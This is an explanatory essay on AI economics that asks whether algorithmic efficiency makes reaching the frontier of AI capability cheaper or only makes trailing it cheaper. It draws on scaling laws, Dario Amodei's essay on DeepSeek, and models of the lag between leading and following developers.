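# Whether algorithmic efficiency lowers the cost of reaching the AI frontier or only of trailing it

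## What it means to reach the frontier or to trail it

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a training method gets from a given amount of computation. Researchers have raised it quickly for more than a decade, so matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper. People who study the industry disagree about whether building the best model in the world also gets cheaper.

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any developer has shown by a given date. It moves whenever someone releases a model stronger than any before it. A developer is *trailing* when it reaches a level of capability that a leader has already reached, and the *lag* is the time between the two events.

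### Compute, scaling laws and efficiency

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to predict the next token (word fragment) in an enormous quantity of text. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token. A small model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A home computer doing a trillion operations a second would take nearly four years, so developers use thousands of specialised chips at once.

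More compute gives predictably better results. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell smoothly, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Researchers call regularities of this kind *scaling laws*. On that curve, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts 11% from what remains. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the curve held that far. But loss is only a proxy for what people care about. A modest fall in loss can bring an ability that the previous model lacked, and researchers predict those abilities much less well than they predict the loss.

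Greater algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed for a given result, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that cheaper training lets more developers reach a fixed level of capability. The *performance effect* is that each developer reaches a higher level on the same budget. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) introduced the two effects for methods that need less data, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied them to compute.

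Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for that task every nine months, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Over four years, those two rates together would cut the cost roughly 160-fold, close to the actual 200-fold fall, with most of the reduction coming from better algorithms.

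A *compute multiplier* is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same result, so a method that halves it has a multiplier of two. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by all the efficiency gained since some reference date. In an essay, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess that efficiency for language models improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The width of that interval matters as much as the best guess, and the estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

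### Fixed targets and moving targets

Public debate tends to conflate three costs: reaching a fixed level of capability, matching the best model available at the time, and surpassing it. A fixed level, such as that of the best model of 2023, stays the same as methods improve, whereas the level needed to match the best model on sale at release rises as other developers improve theirs.

The figures in the following table are invented. They assume that efficiency improves fourfold a year, every developer has the same methods, chip prices stay constant, and the leading developer triples its spending each year. "Going beyond" means training a model with twice the effective compute of the best existing model.

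| | Reaching the best level of year 1 | Matching the best model on the day | Going beyond the best model on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Year 2 | $25 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| Year 3 | $6.25 million | $900 million | $1.8 billion |

By year 3 a newspaper could report that training had become sixteen times cheaper, or nine times dearer, and be right both times.

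Trailing also gets cheaper only if the target stays fixed. A developer content with the level of year 1 pays less every year. But if it wants to stay exactly one year behind the leader, its bill triples along with the leader's, from $25 million in year 2 to $75 million in year 3. If it holds its budget at $25 million, its models still improve every year, but it slips from one year behind to almost a year and a half.

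The middle column rises because the leader chose to spend more, which efficiency gains did not force it to do. Had the leader kept spending $100 million a year, the frontier would still have advanced, and matching it would have cost $100 million each time. Had the leader spent only $25 million in year 2, reaching the frontier would have cost less, but the frontier would not have moved. The cost of reaching the frontier therefore depends heavily on what leading developers do with the money that better methods save them.

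In practice, spending on frontier training has gone up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Costs have grown more slowly than compute mostly because chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year.

The right-hand column probably understates the pioneer's costs because it includes only the larger training run. A pioneer must also find out which ideas work, usually by paying to try many that do not. A follower that already knows which ideas work can avoid some of that expense.

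### Final run, whole programme, price to the user

People quote quite different sums as "the cost" of a single model. *Final-run cost* covers the training run that produced the released model. *Total development cost* adds the experiments, the failed runs, the staff, the data and the chips the developer owns. The *user price* is what a customer pays to run the finished model. The $5.576 million that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous was a final-run cost, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) expressly excludes earlier research and experiments from that figure.

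These sums differed greatly for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the model's final training run cost $40 million and that acquiring the hardware cost $800 million. The first figure covers energy and only the value that the hardware lost during training, since the chips remain useful afterwards. It is the better guide to the economics of one model, while the $800 million is closer to what a newcomer must raise to buy its hardware rather than rent it. Neither figure includes researchers' pay and equity, which made up between 29% and 49% of the total cost of the four models that the paper examines in detail.

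*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds that three companies spent most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than the final runs behind their released models. Final runs took an estimated 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, over later twelve-month periods, they took an estimated 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models that were never released. Cottier and colleagues had estimated that developing a model took only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but they counted the compute for one model at a time, whereas Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers used. The newer estimates are also very uncertain because the companies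 disclosed their spending but not the size of each run.

OpenAI's research compute cost about 155 times as much as MiniMax's final runs, but that ratio compares two different kinds of spending. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute and about 15 times as much on final runs. Only the first ratio suggests that MiniMax has found a different way of making AI.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price users pay for a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for models) falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question in early 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. The price falls fastest just after someone first reaches a score, perhaps because the first seller can charge a premium until rivals arrive. Prices therefore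 reflect competition as well as technology. They also cover running a model, which may be cheap even if training it was expensive, and they track a fixed target. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, report that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year, and add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

Followers can also take shortcuts that make it harder to measure what catching up requires. One is to use an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Another is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

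### Two answers, and what would count for each

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that leading developers put the savings from algorithmic efficiency into better models, so only earlier capabilities get cheaper. Another view is that good methods can replace enough spending for a developer with a far smaller budget to reach the frontier.

A cheap model that comes close to the leaders' performance some months after them, which is the usual news story, is consistent with both answers. The view that only trailing gets cheaper would be supported if leaders spent more even as their methods improved, and if poorer developers reached each new level late, by a lag that better methods did not shorten. The view that reaching the frontier gets cheaper would be supported if a developer with a small fraction of the leaders' total development cost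 equalled or beat the best model available on the day of release. The developer would have to do this more than once and across a broad range of tasks, since developers can tune a model to a particular test. A lag that kept shrinking while the ratio between the budgets stayed the same would also support this second view.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a poorer developer can keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. The last two mainly help a developer catch up, because somebody else has to go first, so only invention offers a way past the frontier. An improvement that everyone adopts leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, so a small developer gains on a large one only through something that helps it more than it helps the large one.

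For a university, a ministry or a mid-sized company with a few tens of millions of dollars, the choice of project depends on whether efficiency lowers the cost of reaching the frontier or only of trailing it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That figure covers the whole company, not the training of one model, but nobody with a limited budget will match it. If efficiency helps only those who trail, it makes sense to find a task for which a fixed level of capability is enough, then wait for the price to fall or start from an open-weight model. If efficiency also lowers the cost of reaching the frontier, a small team with good ideas might reasonably aim higher and put its money into research.

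Either way, the final run is a poor basis for a budget. At the proportions Denain and Wu found, a developer that spends $10 million on its final run would spend between $44 million and $104 million on research compute. A follower should need less research compute because others have done part of the exploring, and MiniMax's figures fit that expectation, though Z.ai's do not.

The choice of target matters even more. Suppose a developer in the invented table sets aside $100 million in year 1, the cost of the best model at the time, and trains in year 3. That budget is sixteen times what it needs to match the best model of year 1, but buys only a ninth of the compute needed to match the best model of year 3.

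## Amodei's argument that savings are spent on better models

Amodei published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* a week after DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in writing before it answers. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen about 17% in response. Amodei wrote to defend American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Those controls would achieve little if a developer could reach the frontier with cheap training, so he had to explain why DeepSeek's low costs did not show that this was possible. His explanation uses what he calls three dynamics: scaling, improvements that shift the scaling curve, and occasional new kinds of training.

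### Scaling and compute multipliers

Amodei uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how performance scales with training spending. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

New methods shift the curve, so each score costs less to reach. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and once in a while of about 10. If such gains multiply together, two gains of 2 or about eight of 1.2 make training four times as efficient.

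His guess at the current trend is also 4x a year. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68x a year, but that left out gains from better engineering and hardware. If the newer guess includes hardware, Epoch AI's estimate that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year would leave about 2.7x a year for everything else, including algorithms.

On the made-up curve, a fourfold efficiency gain lets a developer with a $100 million budget either reach the same 60% for $25 million or keep spending $100 million and reach 72%. Amodei argues that leading developers choose the 72%, and typically raise their budgets as well.

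### Whether DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei applied the trend to DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. He compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" to train. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model equal to those two should cost about a quarter as much a year later. He judged V3 to be weaker by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, meaning that it takes half as much compute to reach V3's level as to reach theirs. Half of a quarter is an eighth, so he concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the year-old American models.

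The expected saving is the yearly trend raised to the number of years between the models, multiplied by the factor by which the newer model is weaker. It depends heavily on both the trend and the dates. Amodei puts Sonnet's training 9 to 12 months before his essay and V3's in November and December 2024, so the gap was closer to seven to ten months than to a year. The table applies the formula to a model that is weaker by a factor of two, for three possible trends.

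| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving after 7 months | After 10 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.0x | 3.6x | 4x |
| 4x | 4.5x | 6.3x | 8x |
| 10x | 7.7x | 13.6x | 20x |

If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.576 million was 3.6 to 9 times lower. On a 2x trend, that saving would be better than expected, perhaps by more than a factor of two. On a 10x trend, which is Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency alone, V3 would look rather expensive. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". His conclusion is about right for a 4x trend and a full year between the models, but if the gap is seven months, any saving above 4.5 times beats the trend.

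The factor of two is also Amodei's judgement, not a measurement. He thought it generous to DeepSeek, and if V3 were weaker than he assumed, its low cost would be less impressive. But if V3 had matched the American models, the expected saving after a year would have been only fourfold, and DeepSeek's would probably have been larger. He adds that Sonnet, released fifteen months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That is a 6.3-fold fall per year in the price users pay, not in the cost of training.

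Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's V3 had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. V3 had not yet matched those models on most tasks, so its lag there was longer. He also denied that DeepSeek was a poorly funded outsider. The press had reported that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and he guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. If he was right, we can learn little from V3 about what a developer with a small total budget can do.

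### The crossover point

R1 was harder to explain as simply trailing the frontier. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, and by January DeepSeek had produced a model that Amodei himself described as similar in scale and results.

Both companies had added a second stage of training. From 2020 to 2023, developers mainly scaled up *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 they began to scale up *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to a good result. It works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

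When a kind of training is new, even the leaders spend little on it. Many companies can afford a tenfold increase from $100,000 to $1 million, which brings a large gain, but very few can afford one from $100 million to $1 billion. Amodei called the early phase a "crossover point", when several companies can make good reasoning models if they already have a strong pretrained model to start from. He expected this phase to end quickly as the leaders raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

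The crossover point allows followers to catch up occasionally without contradicting the rest of the argument. It also makes the argument harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any follower's success to a new method in its cheap early phase. To do so fairly, the defender would have to show that the leaders were still spending little on that method at the time.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that reinforcement learning now scales as pretraining does, with results improving steadily across a wide variety of tasks as training grows. The crossover can close only if that is true, since otherwise a bigger budget would not buy a better model. But steady scaling alone does not show that smaller developers have fallen behind.

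### The premise that carries the argument

Amodei also claims that developers reinvest all the savings in making better models because those models are so valuable. The argument depends on this claim, since better methods do not force leaders to spend more.

Amodei makes this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In one passage, developers put the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost" they had already planned. In another, better methods typically lead them to spend more. On his made-up curve, the weaker form holds if every extra percentage point is worth the same amount to a developer, say $10 million. Raising the budget by 1% always adds about 0.087 of a point, worth $870,000, so it pays to keep raising the budget until 1% of it equals $870,000, which makes the best budget $87 million. A method that doubles efficiency lifts the score by six points but doesn't change the best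 budget, because another 1% still adds 0.087 of a point.

If every point is worth the same, a developer reinvests all its savings and its spending stays the same. Spending rises only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. If the value of a point rose to $30 million, for example, the best budget would be about $260 million. If later points were worth less, the developer would cut its spending.

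Amodei believes that later gains in capability are worth more, at least to businesses. In a July 2025 interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he imagined improving a model from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry. Perhaps 1% of consumers would care, he said, but a drug company might pay ten times more. He also expected the price customers pay for a given level of intelligence to fall, while the price of the best model available stayed about the same. For training costs, he used a stylised example in which each year's model cost ten times as much as the last.

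In the essay, the only limit Amodei acknowledges on reinvestment is how much money a company has. His interview with Patel makes that limit look tighter. Companies must commit to data centres a year or two in advance, and a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year and then took in only $800 billion would go bankrupt. In another stylised example, a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion against $1 billion in running costs, for a profit of $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on the next model. The earlier model's profit can cover only $2 billion of that, so spending can keep growing at this pace only while investors are willing to fund the rest.

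He also told Patel that returns diminish before a company runs out of money to spend. A company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training, could raise the training share to 70%. The extra $20 billion would pay for only 1.4 times as much training, or about three points on the made-up curve, and might do more good if spent on engineers or on serving customers. This claim is weaker than the essay's claim that savings go "entirely" into smarter models. He expects that developers will eventually spend roughly the same on each new model as on the last, while methods keep improving. The frontier would then advance without becoming more expensive to reach.

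Anthropic's own history doesn't fit the argument well. Amodei recalled in the 2025 interview that the company had told investors it could do for $100 million what others could do for $1 billion. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made a similar claim in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals* reports her saying that Anthropic had always had a fraction of its competitors' compute and capital, but had the most powerful models for most of the past several years. By that account, Anthropic reached the frontier with better methods and less money.

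Dario Amodei answers that a shortage of money is temporary, because investors will back a developer that can do the same work for a tenth of the cost. Anthropic had raised almost $20 billion by the time of that interview. An efficient newcomer's spending therefore does not stay low for long. But his answer implies that better methods can bring a less wealthy developer to the frontier, as long as its rivals do not have them.

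### His interests, and what the essay leaves out

Amodei runs a company that sells frontier models and raises money on the expectation that more spending will produce better ones. He also campaigns for export controls, and the case for them is stronger if chips decide who leads. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, he acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect companies like his from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal. These interests do not make his argument wrong, but they are a reason for caution about figures only he can supply, such as Sonnet's training cost, which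 he declined to give exactly.

The largest omission is distillation. In a footnote, Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models, and accepts the company's own account of its training. He was also noncommittal soon afterwards in an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. The omission matters because he attributes V3's low cost entirely to the general trend and the model's relative weakness. If DeepSeek had also learned from American models, its methods were less efficient than his calculation suggests.

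Anthropic has since made distillation central to its explanation. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Chinese developers use it to stay close behind and make up for their lack of compute. In the July 2026 statement, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but not level with them. Trailing is cheap under both explanations. The older explanation, from 2025, implies that the general fall in costs would still help a follower keep pace without access to the leaders' models, while the 2026 explanation implies that such a follower would fall further behind.

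The essay also says little about who discovers the multipliers. Amodei expected both American and Chinese developers to adopt DeepSeek's innovations, which would leave their relative positions unchanged. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". More compute allows more experiments, which uncover more improvements, so the developers with the most compute would gain efficiency fastest. Amodei told Patel that AI coding tools were starting to have a similar effect. He estimated that they sped up work by perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier, and said they gave the leaders a gradually growing advantage. But he also allowed that if AI models learn to produce new models by themselves, that ability could spread through the whole economy and leave nobody with a protected position.

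### What the argument predicts

If Amodei is right, the leaders' spending on training should keep rising. The Marketing AI Institute reported his 2024 guess that a training run then cost around $1 billion and would cost a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. If a leader found a large efficiency gain, cut its training budget and kept its lead, that would be evidence against his argument.

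If Amodei is right, followers should also keep trailing the frontier. His essay does not forecast by how many months, though he told Schneider that a lead of more than two years was not feasible. He expected several developers to produce models of V3's quality very cheaply, and several, probably including DeepSeek, to spend far more on much stronger ones. Whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

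Finally, the crossover should end, with fewer companies able to match the leaders' reasoning models as the leaders spend more on reinforcement learning. Amodei wrote that this would happen "rapidly" but gave no date, so a fair test has to compare followers' results with what the leaders were spending on reinforcement learning at the time.

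## Theory: who gains when training gets cheaper

Amodei's argument depends on what leading companies do with their savings. Pilz and colleagues begin with a simpler case, in which every developer has a fixed budget, has the same methods and uses only the models it trains itself. Even then, cheaper training does not let a poorer developer overtake a richer one.

### Why a shared gain keeps the leader ahead

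Their model turns money into performance in two steps. A developer invests i dollars, and the price performance of its hardware, H, determines how many operations the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, A, determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance p is therefore

p = A(H(i))

Performance here means a direct measurement such as the loss.

As A and H improve, the whole curve of performance against investment moves up and to the left. The upward shift is the performance effect and the leftward shift is the access effect.

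Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, and an ability that a model gains once its performance passes a threshold. At first none of them can afford to train such a model. The large investor trains the first one after one round of improvement, the company can train one after two rounds, and the individual can after three. By then the large investor has moved on to models that the others cannot match.

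When better methods are available to every developer, each gets more performance from the same investment, but their ranking stays the same because performance always rises with investment. Tucker and colleagues concluded that in markets where the best product wins nearly all the customers, such an improvement has no effect on who wins.

The gap between developers can still change. Multiplying every developer's compute by the same factor leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but Tucker and colleagues, who wrote about data, also considered improvements that add the same fixed amount to everyone's supply. If one developer has 100 units and another has 10, and both receive 100 more, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.8. An open-weight model that anyone can build on is more like a fixed addition than a multiplier.

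Performance ceilings also narrow the gap between the leader and its followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them very little since. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a fixed set of commands and would be no more useful if it learned rarer words. A leader that has reached the ceiling gains little from further training, while cheaper training lets others catch up. It may still keep its customers if it has built its model into products that people already use. Where developers' models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a tiny remaining advantage can decide who wins.

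Unequal access to improvements usually favours the leader. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Companies such as Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and probably pay less for them than outsiders do. A multiplier that only the leader has widens the gap exactly as a larger budget would. A follower with a private multiplier of ten could likewise cancel a tenfold difference in budgets for as long as it kept the method secret.

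A follower can use released weights to match a model without doing any training. After Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, for example, anyone who could run the model had its abilities without paying to train it. To surpass the released model, a follower has to do some training of its own.

### How many months a smaller budget costs

In practice, budgets change. Pilz and colleagues report that investment in training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, which widened their lead. A short derivation converts that lead into a length of time.

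Suppose the leader's spending on training grows s-fold a year, and a dollar's worth of training goes e times as far each year. If chips also get cheaper, e includes that. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of s × e a year. A follower with the same methods spends 1/R as much as the leader, so on any given day its effective compute is R times smaller. The leader itself was at that level some time ago, and the number of years since then is the power to which s × e must be raised to give R. Taking logarithms,

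lag in years = ln R / ln(s × e)

In an example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the leader triples its spending each year (s = 3), efficiency improves fourfold a year (e = 4) and the follower spends a tenth as much as the leader (R = 10). The frontier's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the follower trails by ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in spending produce only modest differences in lag. A follower that spends a hundredth as much as the leader trails by 22 months, only twice as long as one that spends a tenth as much. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that spending no longer matters. With these inputs, a follower that trails by six months should be spending between a third and a quarter as much as the leader. If it spends only a tenth as much, it has gained a further factor of almost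 three in efficiency from another source, perhaps better methods of its own or training on the leader's outputs.

A follower on a fixed budget does worse, because R triples every year along with the leader's spending. Its lag grows by ln 3 / ln 12 = 0.44 years, or about 5 months, each year. If it starts 11 months behind, it is 27 months behind three years later. Its models keep improving, but at 56% of the frontier's pace.

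The next table varies the inputs, all of them still illustrative.

| Growth in leader's spending per year | Efficiency gain per year | Lag at a tenth of the leader's spending | Further lag per year on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2x | 15 months | 7 months |
| 3x | 4x | 11 months | 5 months |
| 3x | 10x | 8 months | 4 months |
| none | 4x | 20 months | none |

Faster shared efficiency gains shorten the follower's lag, because it can afford to match the leader's past models sooner. They don't change the cost of matching the leader's current model, because both developers benefit equally. Lags can therefore shrink while the frontier gets more expensive. If the ratio between the two budgets stays the same, a shorter lag is evidence of a cheaper frontier only if it shrank by more than faster shared progress would explain.

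### If leaders stop reinvesting

The bottom row of the table describes a leader that keeps spending but stops raising its budget. The lag of a follower spending a tenth as much rises over time from 11 months to 20, because the frontier now advances only fourfold a year and a tenfold difference in compute takes longer to cover. But the follower's prospects are better. It no longer falls further behind on a fixed budget, and if it can triple its spending every year, it catches up in about 25 months.

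If the leader instead takes the whole gain as savings, cutting its spending by three quarters each year, the frontier does not advance. The cost of reaching it falls fourfold a year, and a follower on a fixed budget gets there after 20 months. This is the only case in which efficiency makes the frontier cheaper without qualification, and no leader would choose it while building better models is profitable.

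A leader might have to cut its spending, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut this spending sharply if it does not bring in revenue.

The calculation also assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after the leaders cut back, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to find better methods. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth of all research and development compute eventually halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, partly because algorithms improve more slowly.

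Followers would also slow down as they caught up, because much of their progress comes from copying and there would be less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. In Gan's calibration, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts completely. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and at equal capability its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so a leader could slow down a great deal and still stay ahead. Gan took the six and twelve months from a published scenario and derived the 81% from them, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of any real company.

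### The case that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach the opposite conclusion from similar premises. They too assume that leaders raise their spending every year and that everyone shares the gains in efficiency. But they measure the gap between developers in loss, with a scaling law in which a model trained with effective compute C has a loss of

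L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other term is avoidable loss, which shrinks as compute grows.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. One developer, the "meek" one, never raises its budget, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The other raises its investment about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

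With these numbers, the gap in loss widens to 0.20 after three years and four months, when the leader is spending about $70,000 on a model. It then narrows to 0.09 after ten years, although the leader now spends about $340 million against the meek developer's $1,000, and to 0.01 after twenty. The leader's avoidable loss falls faster, by 34% a year against the meek developer's 19%, but the leader soon has little left to remove while the meek developer still has plenty. This is the same mechanism as the performance ceiling of Pilz and colleagues, except that the limit here is a minimum loss.

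The date of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law. With the older, flatter curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after about a decade instead of three years. The twenty-year figure is also unrealistic, since by then the leader would be spending over $100 trillion on one model. However, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap hardly changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years.

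The lag formula gives a very different picture of the same two developers. At these growth rates, the meek developer falls behind by almost six months each year, so after ten years it is nearly five years behind, though its loss is only 0.09 higher. Both descriptions are correct. The models of Pilz and Gundlach are consistent on how much compute each developer has and on who reaches any given level of performance first, but they don't settle whether being five years behind still matters when the difference in loss is so small.

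Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence that it doesn't. They fitted a curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the gap in predicted scores also opens and then closes. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved rapidly towards the best available scores on a harder version of the exam, but that comparison uses the price of running a model rather than training it. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive.

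### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in ability

Another of their tests is less reassuring than they suggest. They calculate how much text an ideal observer, who can see the probability each model assigns to every word, would need to tell with 95% confidence which model is better. The observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss. For the gap of about 0.01 after twenty years, that is some 220 tokens, a longish paragraph. A human reader would need far more, but a difference that an ideal observer can detect within a paragraph could still matter a good deal over a month's work.

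Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time and 693 for one that is right 99.9% of the time, although the two differ by only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

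Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether real models behave like this. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The formula is too simple in one respect, because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Training models to reason before answering removed that problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps in a single turn without reasoning, whereas R1, built from it, managed more than 100. So the length of task a model can complete depends on compute, but a new method can also multiply it, and a small developer can adopt one.

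Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have since qualified their conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Squaring compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations raises this double logarithm by only 0.69. The length of task a model can complete grows much faster than that.

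They illustrate this with a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The length of software task that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubled about every seven months. A developer on a fixed budget moves along the same trend at about 55% of the frontier's pace, almost exactly the 56% from the lag formula. Their constants produce these stylised figures if both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023.

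| | Leader | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks after 5 years | 96% | 69% |
| Success on one-hour tasks after 10 years | over 99.9% | 97% |
| Task length at 50% success after 5 years | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Task length at 50% success after 10 years | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

Between the fifth year and the tenth, the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 27 percentage points to under 3, while the leader goes from handling tasks 15 times as long to 200 times as long. Customers who want to hand over a project that takes several years would have no alternative to the leader's model, but those who want one-hour tasks done reliably would eventually have little reason to pay for it, just as a cheap smartphone is now enough to beat any human at chess.

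The measure without an upper limit is more relevant to the cost of reaching the frontier, because a test no longer shows where the frontier is once every serious developer scores 97% on it. The meek-models argument is strongest when applied to trailing the frontier, where it explains why a fixed budget will eventually be enough for any task of fixed difficulty. But the argument for a lasting gap also depends on extrapolation. It assumes that long tasks will keep getting easier with compute at the rate seen so far, and part of the evidence for that rate comes from estimated scores.

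### When efficiency depends on scale

In all of these calculations, a better method gives every developer the same percentage gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite training experiments suggesting that pretraining efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If the lag calculation uses those rates and the leader triples its spending each year, a developer on a fixed budget falls nearly ten months further behind each year, compared with six and a half if its efficiency had also improved 2.5-fold a year.

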